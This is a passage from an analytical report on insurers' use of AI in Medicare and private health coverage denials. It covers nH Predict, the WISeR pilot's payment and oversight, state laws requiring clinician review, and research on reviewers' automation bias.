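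For a patient with a predicted stay of 16 days, a 3% margin is about 12 hours and a 1% margin is less than four. No therapist can predict that precisely when a patient will be able to climb stairs. If managers applied the target to the average of a coordinator's cases, one patient could stay longer than predicted only if another left earlier than predicted.

UnitedHealth said that nH Predict isn't used to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and said that physicians decide coverage under Medicare's criteria. Even if that is accurate and the physician applies the right criteria to each file, a coordinator under pressure to meet the target chooses when to send the file and may have prepared the summary. Reviewers tend to follow a machine's advice anyway, and the target gave coordinators another reason to follow it.

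*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of authorization requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Company documents described a working group that looked at predicting which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

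UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterized its practices and the Medicare Advantage program. The figures show a steep rise, but they are weaker evidence about nH Predict because they count requests for approval, while the model mainly estimates when an approved stay should end. Insurers had also relaxed some authorization rules early in the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusually low starting point.

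The main lawsuit is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth ended coverage after 19 days of therapy, and the family paid for his care until he died. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because the court could decide them by asking whether UnitedHealth had kept its written promise that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the nH Predict algorithm had in fact replaced the clinicians.

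### The "90% error rate"

Many accounts of the Lokken case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases this figure on its allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

If patients appeal 0.2% of 10,000 denials and win 18 of those 20 appeals, we learn nothing about the other 9,980 denials. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 20 aren't a fair sample. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed denials of all kinds, so a high reversal rate isn't unique to nH Predict.

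Even a complete count of wrongful denials wouldn't measure the model's accuracy. Suppose the model predicts 16 days and the patient needs 17. The prediction is very good, but ending coverage on day 16 is still wrong, and an appeal should succeed. If the model predicts 30 days and the patient goes home after 16, the prediction is terrible, but there is no denial to appeal.

A proper test would compare predicted stays with the stays patients needed, using only patients whose coverage did not depend on the prediction. Otherwise, if a tool predicts a 16-day stay, the insurer stops paying on day 16, and the patient leaves because the family can't afford another day, the prediction looks accurate even if the patient needed more care.

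### Who decides under WISeR

More information is public about WISeR, the Medicare pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Terzo (2026) writes in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* that the pilot could affect about 6.4 million people. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including epidural steroid injections, some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

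CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) justifies the model by citing an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful. It also cites the savings from earlier authorization programs in traditional Medicare, such as the one for repeated ambulance trips.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision from May, describes the WISeR workflow. A doctor who wants to give an injection can ask for approval in advance, either from the technology company assigned to the state or through the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims. If the company approves, the contractor will generally pay the claim later. If it refuses, the contractor must deny the claim. A doctor can also give the injection without asking first, but the contractor then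 holds the claim until the company has reviewed the records. Before WISeR, fewer than 1% of Medicare claims received this kind of manual review.

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the formal human step is a medical review by a licensed clinician before any request is refused. A doctor who disagrees can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

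CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) is a little looser. It requires the clinician's review but also lets companies refuse requests that contain technical errors or are "otherwise insufficient". CMS expects a decision within three days, or two in urgent cases, and the guide sets no minimum for how long or how closely the clinician must look at the file. CMS says it audits the companies' decisions, which is the most direct check on whether the clinicians' reviews are sound.

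### What a refusal pays

The regional contractors receive the cost of doing their reviews. The WISeR companies receive a share of what Medicare doesn't spend. For a refused authorization request, the formula in the guide is

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area on a visit that includes the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so companies don't get credit for savings that predate them. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

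With an invented benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 4%, the possible payments are:

| What happens to the request | Payment to the company |
| --- | --- |
| Approved | $0 |
| Refused, best quality band | $240 |
| Refused, middle quality band | $228 |
| Refused, lowest quality band | $216 |
| Refused, then approved after the doctor resubmits it within 120 days | $0 |
| Refused, then paid after a successful appeal | $0, and CMS takes back any payment already made |

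The company with the worst quality score still earns 90% as much per refusal as the company with the best. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the program, makes the same criticism. But CMS can also impose stronger penalties, such as withholding all payment, demanding a corrective action plan or removing a company from the program. It also pays only once per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, so a careless refusal can bring the company extra work for no extra money.

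The appeal safeguard has a large gap because a refused authorization request can't be appealed directly. To appeal, the doctor must first give the injection, bill for it and receive a denial. Few clinics will want to do that for a patient who may be unable to pay. If the patient gives up after the refusal, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its $240.

Resubmission is the more practical remedy because it doesn't require treating the patient first. But it cancels the payment only if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of the original decision. If a patient spends five months collecting therapy notes from another clinic and is then approved, the company can still be paid for the first refusal.

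### Overdue decisions and disputed refusals

EFF published about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September 2026. In October it released over 800 more, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduce. The second batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the program's first three months. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, summarizes them for Newsweek:

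| Company and state | Date of letter (2026) | Problem CMS raised | Company's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | Online portal still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late, compressed start and said technical faults had not affected clinical review |
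| Virtix, Washington | March 17 | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None in the release |

Most of these complaints concern the delivery of decisions. Zyter's clinicians may have reviewed every file carefully, as the company says, but that would not have helped a patient whose doctor never received the decision. The letter to Virtix is more serious because CMS also questioned whether the company's denials followed the program's guidance. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to the law firm Parker Poe's client note *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

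Virtix refused 53% of the requests it reviewed in the first three months, far above the 12% of standard requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2025. But those insurers review all kinds of care, while WISeR covers only services where CMS expected to find waste. Some of the refusals may also reflect missing paperwork from clinics new to the process. The rate alone doesn't show whether Virtix's clinicians read the files. Records of how long they spent, or an independent second review of a sample, would be much better evidence.

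The total number of refusals is also uncertain. EFF says two companies refused over 20,000 requests between them in three months, while Terzo, writing about the same release, gives 5,944 for two companies. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, and one figure may be a count of something other than refusals.

Virtix has since made it easier for providers to leave the process. Its *WISeR Model* page says that the company exempts providers with an average approval rate of 80%, compared with CMS's standard threshold of 90%. Still, a provider whose approval rate was no higher than the company's average in the first three months would be well below 80%.

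About a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the start date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the system was ready. That is safer for patients than letting unfinished software lead to wrongful denials. Ohio doctors still complained of long waits. A claim needs a tracking number from Medicare's system, and one provider reported waiting more than a month and a half for that number while clinics canceled patients' surgery.

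Delays like this may not show up in the official response times. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the 72-hour limit applies to the technology company, and that requests sent through a regional contractor may take longer. According to Healthcare Dive, 31 House Democrats are concerned that the published times cover only the period up to the company's decision and leave out the wait for the tracking number. In a letter that June, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), the lawmakers complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the program. One request in the records EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days.

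A clinic's clerical mistake can also lead to a denial. CGS, Ohio's regional contractor, warns in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* that if a clinic uses the wrong letter as a cover sheet, Innovaccer may be unable to match the records to the claim. The claim may then be denied for missing records even though the clinic sent them.

As Hanson points out, the records don't establish that patients permanently lost care they needed. There is better evidence of delay. Washington's state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had regular spinal injections for several years. In February he drove two and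 a half hours to the clinic and learned that he now needed approval. He got the injection on a second trip about a month later. The clinic then asked him to come back a third time to fill in a form about how he felt. He hasn't gone, so his next request could lack a measurement of whether the last injection worked.

Delays would cause more harm if CMS extended the program to urgent care. A June 2025 planning document lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. CMS has so far moved more cautiously. In April 2026 it postponed review of two services in the original plan, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for spinal stenosis, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

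### GAO's finding on authority

After four senators raised the question, GAO considered whether the law required CMS to submit the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The answer depended partly on whether the notice substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients.

GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the technology companies. The contractor still issues the denial, but it has to follow the company's decision. The health department argued that WISeR was voluntary and changed none of Medicare's coverage criteria. GAO disagreed, because although the companies had volunteered to join, doctors in the six states could choose only between requesting approval in advance and having their claims reviewed before payment. GAO also relied on earlier court rulings that a change in who decides can affect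 people's rights even if the criteria stay the same.

The four-question test from earlier can also be applied to an organization. Here, the regional contractor issues the denial under its own name but can't depart from the output. GAO found that the companies' technology and their pay could affect decisions, which was enough to make the notice a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress. It did not find that the AI made the decisions or that any particular denial was wrong. It noted the requirement for a clinician and said the program's effects on coverage were still unclear.

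The program is still running. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill in June that would have banned funding for it, but the bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law without the ban. The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to block funding.

### Fewer injections, for unclear reasons

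The best evidence on what WISeR does to care comes from Neprash and Barnett's *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization in Medicare*, which the medical journal JAMA published in October 2026. It uses electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country during the program's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the main changes in use:

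| Services | WISeR states | Other states | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | 21 |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% | 18 |
| Services planned for WISeR but never introduced | −2% | +5% | 7, not statistically significant |

If doctors in the six states had simply become more cautious about all such procedures, use of the unreviewed services in the last row should have fallen by a similar amount. It fell much less, so the review process probably caused most of the drop. It may not have caused all of it, because the unreviewed services still showed a gap a third as large as the one for injections, though that seven-point gap could be due to chance. Levin-Scherz estimates the overall effect at about 15% for injections and 20% for the other services.

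The records also include patients who aren't on Medicare, whom WISeR doesn't affect, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger than the overall fall.

Neprash and Barnett could not determine whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. The totals count useless injections the same as ones that would have helped someone walk. They also don't distinguish procedures that were refused from those that were delayed or that doctors stopped requesting. The effect faded between the first quarter and the second, and backlogs could explain some of that. If 459 decisions are late in February, some injections move to the spring even if the company approves every request. Doctors may also have learned what to write in their requests.

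The study can't isolate the effect of AI either, because no state had the same authorization rules with human reviewers and no software. Medicare's earlier authorization program for ambulance trips also cut use sharply, without involving technology companies. The authorization requirement itself may account for most of the reduction.

### Time, targets, pay, software and authority

Human review failed for different reasons in these cases, and a remedy for one would do little for another. One way to distinguish the cases is to ask whether giving the reviewer ten more minutes with the file would have helped.

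| Problem | Clearest case | Would ten more minutes have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little time | Cigna | Yes, if the doctor had the patient's record as well as the codes |
| A target for the outcome | nH Predict | Not much, because a coordinator who disagreed would still miss the target |
| Pay for refusals | WISeR | Perhaps, but a borderline request would still earn money only if refused |
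| Poor software | Genzeon, Innovaccer and Zyter | No, since the answer could still fail to reach the doctor |
| No authority to disagree | Medicare's regional contractors under WISeR | No, because they have to follow the company's decision |

UMR fits none of these rows well. According to the Labor Department, reviewers had no role under UMR's rule until the patient objected.

Pay attracts the most criticism, but the evidence that it changed decisions is weaker than the evidence on time or targets. All six WISeR companies are paid under the same formula, but Innovaccer planned to approve everything at first, though it would earn nothing from approvals, while Virtix refused more than half of requests. Employers, not UMR, would have paid the claims that UMR was denying. The formula gives companies a reason to refuse borderline requests, and it may well lead them to do so, but showing that would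 require comparing similar requests reviewed under different payment schemes.

The evidence on targets is stronger because internal documents tied employees' performance to the model's predicted length of stay. Such targets can lead to denials of necessary care even if no one intends them. A manager may believe that most patients stay too long, and a coordinator may agree in most cases. But when a patient needs to stay longer than predicted, the coordinator has to choose between an accurate judgment and a good performance review.

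## What the law requires before care is denied

In the US, the rules an insurer must follow to deny care depend on the type of coverage. Federal regulations govern Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, and states regulate the insurance that people and many smaller employers buy. A separate federal law covers health plans that employers fund themselves. Two patients with the same condition and the same insurer's name on their cards can therefore have quite different rights.

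### Medicare Advantage

The current rules for Medicare Advantage have applied since January 1, 2024. If a plan expects to refuse care as not medically necessary, even in part, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The regulation, 42 CFR 422.566(d) (Federal Register, 2023), requires the reviewer to have a current, unrestricted license and expertise appropriate to the service, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The reviewer doesn't always have to share the treating doctor's specialty, so someone other than a pain specialist may review a spinal injection. The rule also applies when a plan uses an equivalent term for medical necessity.

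Under another regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), a plan must base its decision on Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, and not on any one of these alone. The current text is in *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

Neither regulation mentions software. CMS explained how both apply to algorithms in a memo to the plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (February 2024). Plans may use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions, but they remain responsible for following the rules. An algorithm that determines coverage from a larger data set, instead of from the patient's own history and notes, does not comply.

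The memo uses predicted length of stay as an example. A plan may predict that a patient will need 16 days of rehabilitation, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" the care. The plan may send notice that coverage is ending only after someone has reassessed the patient, and only if the patient no longer needs that level of care. This rules out the workflow described earlier, in which payment stops on day 16 unless a reviewer extends it. If the patient files a fast-track appeal, the plan must prove that ending coverage was correct.

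The memo also limits how plans can use what a model learns from old decisions. Plans can write their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must publish those criteria with the supporting evidence. A model trained on past denials might learn to score injection requests lower if the patient never tried a certain drug. If neither Medicare's criteria nor the plan's published ones mention the drug, the plan can't cite that as a reason to refuse the injection. But a patient would have trouble discovering that the model had applied such a rule.

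Once a plan has authorized care, it can't later deny payment for lack of medical necessity, and it can reopen the decision only for good cause or on reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. These limits protect patients after software approves their requests, but they also make a mistaken automatic approval more expensive for the plan, which is a reason to set the approval threshold carefully.

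These rules are fairly strong on the grounds for a denial but weaker on how the reviewer should work. The regulation requires a professional to review the plan's decision, called the "organization determination". It sets no minimum review time and doesn't expressly require the reviewer to read the notes rather than a summary. A plan could argue that a physician who reads a drafted denial has reviewed the determination.

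CMS has not tightened the rules since. In November 2024 it proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The final rule of April 2025 left this out, although CMS said it would continue to consider regulating AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. CMS's summary of the next year's rule, *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), lists no AI safeguards either. That rule also stops requiring plans' utilization management committees to publish a yearly health equity analysis. Plans must still obey the law against discrimination, but outsiders will have less information to check whether they do.

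### What the states demand

State insurance laws generally cover commercial plans that the state regulates and privately managed Medicaid plans, but not Medicare Advantage, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, also summarizes state laws. The table gives the main requirement of each of 11 state laws, several of which have other requirements too.

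| State law | Effective date | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | A competent licensed clinician makes the final decision on medical necessity |
| Maryland HB 1563 | June 1, 2026 | Insurers report their denials every quarter and disclose whether they used AI |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, and only a licensed professional may deny |
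| Arizona HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | A medical director reviews each medical denial and exercises independent judgment |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Indiana HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | A health professional reviews the medical record before an insurer downcodes a claim using AI |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | Decisions rest on the patient's own history, and insurers certify their AI use each year |
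| Colorado HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional reviews each medical denial |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each denial |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Reviewers exercise independent judgment, and insurers disclose their AI use |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | A person reviews every downcoding decision |

(Silverboard and colleagues give the Georgia bill's number as SB 544. RISE has SB 444, as does PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, which reports an analysis by another law firm, so 444 is probably right.)

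The most common rule forbids insurers from denying care based on software alone. In Iowa, AI may do the initial review of an authorization request, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make any final decision to refuse it. RISE summarizes Washington's version as "never the sole means to deny, delay, or modify care". The word "sole" weakens such a rule because it doesn't specify how much a person must contribute to the decision.

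Other laws reserve the decision for a clinician. California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed physician or other licensed provider who is competent in the clinical issues to make the final decision on medical necessity. The law applies before, during and after care. KFF reports that an Illinois law on utilization review, separate from the downcoding law in the table, requires a "clinical peer" to make medical denials and bans relying solely on an "algorithmic automated process". Georgia's law is more permissive and expressly lets AI take part in decision-making, as long as a licensed provider reviews and approves any denial.

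Arizona and Utah regulate how the reviewer reaches a decision as well as who the reviewer is. The Arizona Legislature's *Denial of prior authorization; review of prior authorization* requires the medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The director may still read the software's recommendation but has to reach a judgment that doesn't depend on it. The same applies to a recommendation from a nurse or an outside vendor.

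Maryland's HB 1563 requires insurers to tell the state's insurance commissioner every quarter how many denials they issued, for which types of service, and whether they used AI or other software in making them. The commissioner can investigate a significant increase. Washington also requires insurers to report how many authorization requests they denied with the help of AI. These counts could reveal a sudden change, but they are a poor measure of the software's influence. One insurer might report all its denials as AI-assisted because AI sorts its incoming faxes, while another might count only those where AI made a recommendation and report almost none.

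Indiana and Illinois deal with downcoding. Indiana's law would require a health professional to check the medical record before AI could lower a code. In the earlier example of the level 4 visit for back pain, the reviewer should find the note about leg weakness. The law also bars providers from using AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them.

The Illinois law bars payers from using algorithms to bypass the billing information the provider submitted. A person must check every downcoding decision against the American Medical Association's current coding guidelines. Under those guidelines, the level of an office visit depends mainly on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent, so a proper check would usually require the visit note as well as the claim. This protection starts in 2028.

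### A signature after a glance

Suppose an insurer's software recommends denying a spinal injection because it finds no record of physical therapy, even though the therapy notes are on page 31 of the file. A licensed physician with the right expertise looks at the recommendation for five seconds and signs the denial without opening the notes.

This is most clearly a breach in Arizona, because the physician relied on a single recommendation and exercised no independent judgment. Utah's law should give the same result once it takes effect, since PYMNTS describes a similar ban on relying solely on someone else's recommendation. The breach is nearly as clear in Washington, where reviewers must evaluate the patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendation and the individual circumstances. This physician evaluated none of them.

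California's law probably forbids it too. The law allows only a competent clinician to determine medical necessity, and someone who never looked at the patient's condition can hardly have done so. The insurer would argue that a licensed physician made the final decision, but that is true only in a formal sense.

Iowa's "sole basis" rule leaves more room for argument. The insurer could claim that its denial had two bases, the software's recommendation and the physician's agreement. The patient could reply that a physician who agrees without reviewing the case adds no second basis. The patient has the better argument, because otherwise an insurer could comply by paying someone to approve the software's recommendations without reading them. But a court that read the words narrowly might count the physician's signature as a second basis.

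In Georgia, the outcome would depend on whether five seconds count as a review. The rule that AI can't supersede the clinical peer's judgment would do little to help the patient, because the peer agreed with the software.

Maryland's reporting law would allow the signature if the insurer reported using AI. The state's earlier law, HB 820 of 2025, might still help the patient because it requires AI tools to consider the patient's medical history, and this tool missed page 31.

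A Medicare Advantage plan would have a similar problem. It could argue that the physician reviewed the determination, as 42 CFR 422.566(d) requires, but not that the decision rested on the clinical notes. The plan's position would improve if the software had read every page correctly and the therapy really was missing. The physician would have done no more work, yet the decision would arguably rest on the notes. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment would still apply, which is why it offers better protection as software becomes more accurate. (Texas's ban on using software to make a denial even "partly" would probably cover the glance as well.)

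### Employer plans, administrative denials and Medicaid

The largest gap in the state laws is for self-insured plans, which private employers fund themselves. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law on employee benefits, exempts these plans from most state insurance laws, and KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in one. In Arizona, for example, employees whose company buys insurance from a state-regulated insurer have a right to independent medical judgment, but those in a self-insured plan probably don't, even if the same insurer's staff review both groups' requests.

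ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what this means when software does part of the reviewing. Employers must also act in the interests of plan members and monitor their vendors. KFF reports that this duty has rarely been applied to health plans, and that members have not yet won lawsuits against employers over it. The Labor Department's case against UMR shows that the federal government can act against bulk denials without a law on AI, but the department had to sue to get a settlement from one company. Patients in self-insured plans, like others with private coverage, can still ask for an independent external review after a denial.

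Many of the same rules don't apply to administrative denials. In Medicare Advantage, a plan may refuse care because the provider is outside its network or because the office didn't follow the authorization procedure. The program requires a professional's review only for decisions about medical necessity, and most state AI laws have a similar limit. If software wrongly reports that a clinic never requested approval, the insurer may be able to refuse payment without any clinician seeing the file.

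The stated reason for a denial can affect whether a clinician has to review it. When therapy notes are missing from a request for an injection, one insurer may write that the injection was not medically necessary and another that the request was incomplete. The patient goes without treatment either way, but only the first insurer clearly has to involve a clinician. A safer law would require a person to check any refusal that keeps a patient from getting care, including one for missing paperwork. Someone without a medical license could check a paperwork refusal by looking for the missing page and calling the clinic.

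Medicaid's rules don't directly address automation. If a private company manages a state's Medicaid coverage, federal regulations require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services. Software is presumably not an individual, so this should rule out a denial that no person has seen. But it's still unclear whether a person who quickly signs off on the software's denial has made the decision. The rule also applies only to managed care, so it doesn't cover requests that a state agency reviews itself.

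States can fill some of this gap through their contracts with the companies, for example by requiring them to disclose their use of AI in prior authorization. The Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress, had issued draft recommendations on automation in Medicaid prior authorization by May 2026, according to KFF. MACPAC's recommendations do not bind states or the companies unless Congress, CMS or a state adopts them.

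### Delay without a denial

A rule about who may deny care doesn't help a patient whose request is still waiting. Arizona's statute applies when an insurer is about to issue a "direct denial", so a request could wait for weeks without the statute applying. Iowa and Washington restrict the use of AI to delay care as well as to deny it. If an Iowa insurer kept a request at the back of the queue only because of a low priority score, the patient could argue that AI was the sole basis for the delay. The insurer would probably answer that a shortage of reviewers caused the delay.

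Medicare Advantage has a more useful rule. According to the copy of the appeal regulations published by CustomsMobile, a plan's failure to approve or provide care in time counts as a decision the patient can appeal if the delay would harm the patient's health. The patient doesn't have to wait for a denial letter, but does have to know about this right and show that waiting would do harm, which is difficult for someone in pain who has heard nothing from the plan.

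For certain plans covering people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, a missed deadline counts as a denial, and the plan must send a notice that day explaining how to appeal. The patient doesn't have to prove harm or find out where the request is. Software could easily send this notice, since it needs only the date of the request and the deadline. Extending the rule to other insurers would give patients a way to challenge a delay, though it wouldn't get them treated sooner if the appeal was slow too.

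### Enforcement

A denial letter doesn't show whether a physician spent five seconds on the case or an hour. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per case became public only because journalists obtained company records. Patients can rarely get such records without suing, and few will sue over a denied injection.

California, Maryland and Texas let state officials inspect the AI tools that insurers use for utilization review. But inspecting an algorithm won't show whether a physician disagreed with its output or opened the patient's chart. To find out, officials would need the records of individual reviews and a sample of the patients' files to compare them with.

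Some laws rely on insurers to report on themselves. In Alabama, insurers certify each year that their AI doesn't rely on group data or discriminate, and that they check it periodically for accuracy. The requirement has some force because a false certification could get an insurer into legal trouble. But a company that hasn't measured its reviews may sincerely believe they are sound and certify them.

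States without a specific law can still use their general laws against unfair or deceptive practices. All 50 states have such laws, which attorneys general enforce and which sometimes let consumers sue directly. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had also issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the NAIC, the organization of state insurance regulators. The bulletin states that insurers' decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, and that regulators may ask for testing and audit records, including those of outside vendors. This helps a regulator who already has a reason to investigate, but it doesn't create a new right to a clinician's judgment.

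Lawsuits are slow, and Medicare patients normally have to finish the program's appeals process before they can sue. In the Lokken case over nH Predict, the judge waived this requirement because waiting might cause many patients irreparable harm. The waiver matters for elderly patients who may not live long enough to finish several rounds of appeal.

### The push to preempt state AI laws

The Trump administration wants federal law to override many of the states' AI laws. Congressional Republicans tried and failed to include a 10-year ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget law. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funding from states with "burdensome AI regulations". In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy.

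In 2026 the administration followed with recommendations to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It proposes national standards that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. It contains no recommendations specific to health insurance, so it's unclear whether state laws on AI denials would be preempted. In May 2026, KFF still described preemption as an open question for Congress.

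An executive order can't cancel a state statute. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* notes this but warns that the threat of a federal lawsuit could discourage states from enforcing their laws or passing new ones. Several states, including Alabama, Georgia and Utah, still enacted laws in the first five months of 2026. Insurers must obey such laws once they take effect, unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them.

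The administration argues that differing state rules make the United States less competitive in AI. That argument applies better to laws about how companies build AI models than to a rule about who may sign a denial. States regulated health insurance long before insurers used AI, and developers don't have to redesign their language models because Arizona requires a physician to review a file before a denial.

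Insurers' more practical complaint is that requirements vary by state. RISE, which organizes conferences for health plans, describes a growing patchwork of disclosure formats, audit expectations and reporting dates. A national insurer might need to count AI-assisted denials one way for Maryland and another for Washington. A single reporting format would save work without weakening protections for patients. The case for overriding the rest of the laws is weaker, because RISE also finds that they mostly share two core requirements, that a clinician have the final say on denials and that decisions reflect the individual patient. An insurer that met the strictest version everywhere would satisfy much of what the other states require. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, but a patient can't enforce a voluntary pledge as easily as a statute.

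Physicians worry more about denials than about the number of different rules. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 61% said they were concerned that health plans' use of AI was increasing prior authorization denials. From their point of view, a national standard would be an improvement if it matched Arizona's law and also covered self-insured employer plans, which states can't regulate. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them with something comparable, many patients with private insurance would lose their only specific protection against a denial by software.

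The wording of a state's law may affect whether it survives a federal ban on state AI regulation. Arizona's section on denials doesn't mention AI, algorithms or software. It governs how medical directors review a denial, whatever the source of the recommendation, so it would be difficult to classify as an AI law. California and Washington name AI in their rules, which makes those rules more vulnerable to a ban. A state that wants to keep its patients protected under such a ban could regulate the physician's review without mentioning software.

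## Designing the reviewer's decision

Many of the laws above require a clinician to judge a denial, and Arizona's requires that judgment to be independent. But the insurer chooses what the clinician sees first, how much time the clinician has for each file and which results count as good work. Those choices largely determine whether the judgment is independent in practice.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the software left out

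*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person adopts wrong advice without checking it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The physician in the earlier example made the first kind of error by signing a denial after five seconds without opening the therapy notes. The second kind could occur if the software correctly reports that a patient has had only two weeks of treatment but omits new weakness in one leg, which can make waiting dangerous. Everything on the screen is true, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to look further.

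Language models seem especially prone to leaving things out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on the kind of questions that family doctors send to specialists, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. They warn that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) finds that a model with a narrow task can leave out a warning sign it would otherwise report, and argues that a clinician is unlikely to recover the missing sign. Software that has to count weeks of treatment could leave out the leg weakness for the same reason.

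### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received sound recommendations for all six patients. For the others, the researchers deliberately put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

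Physicians who received sound AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice affected half the cases, so if performance on the other half was unchanged, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

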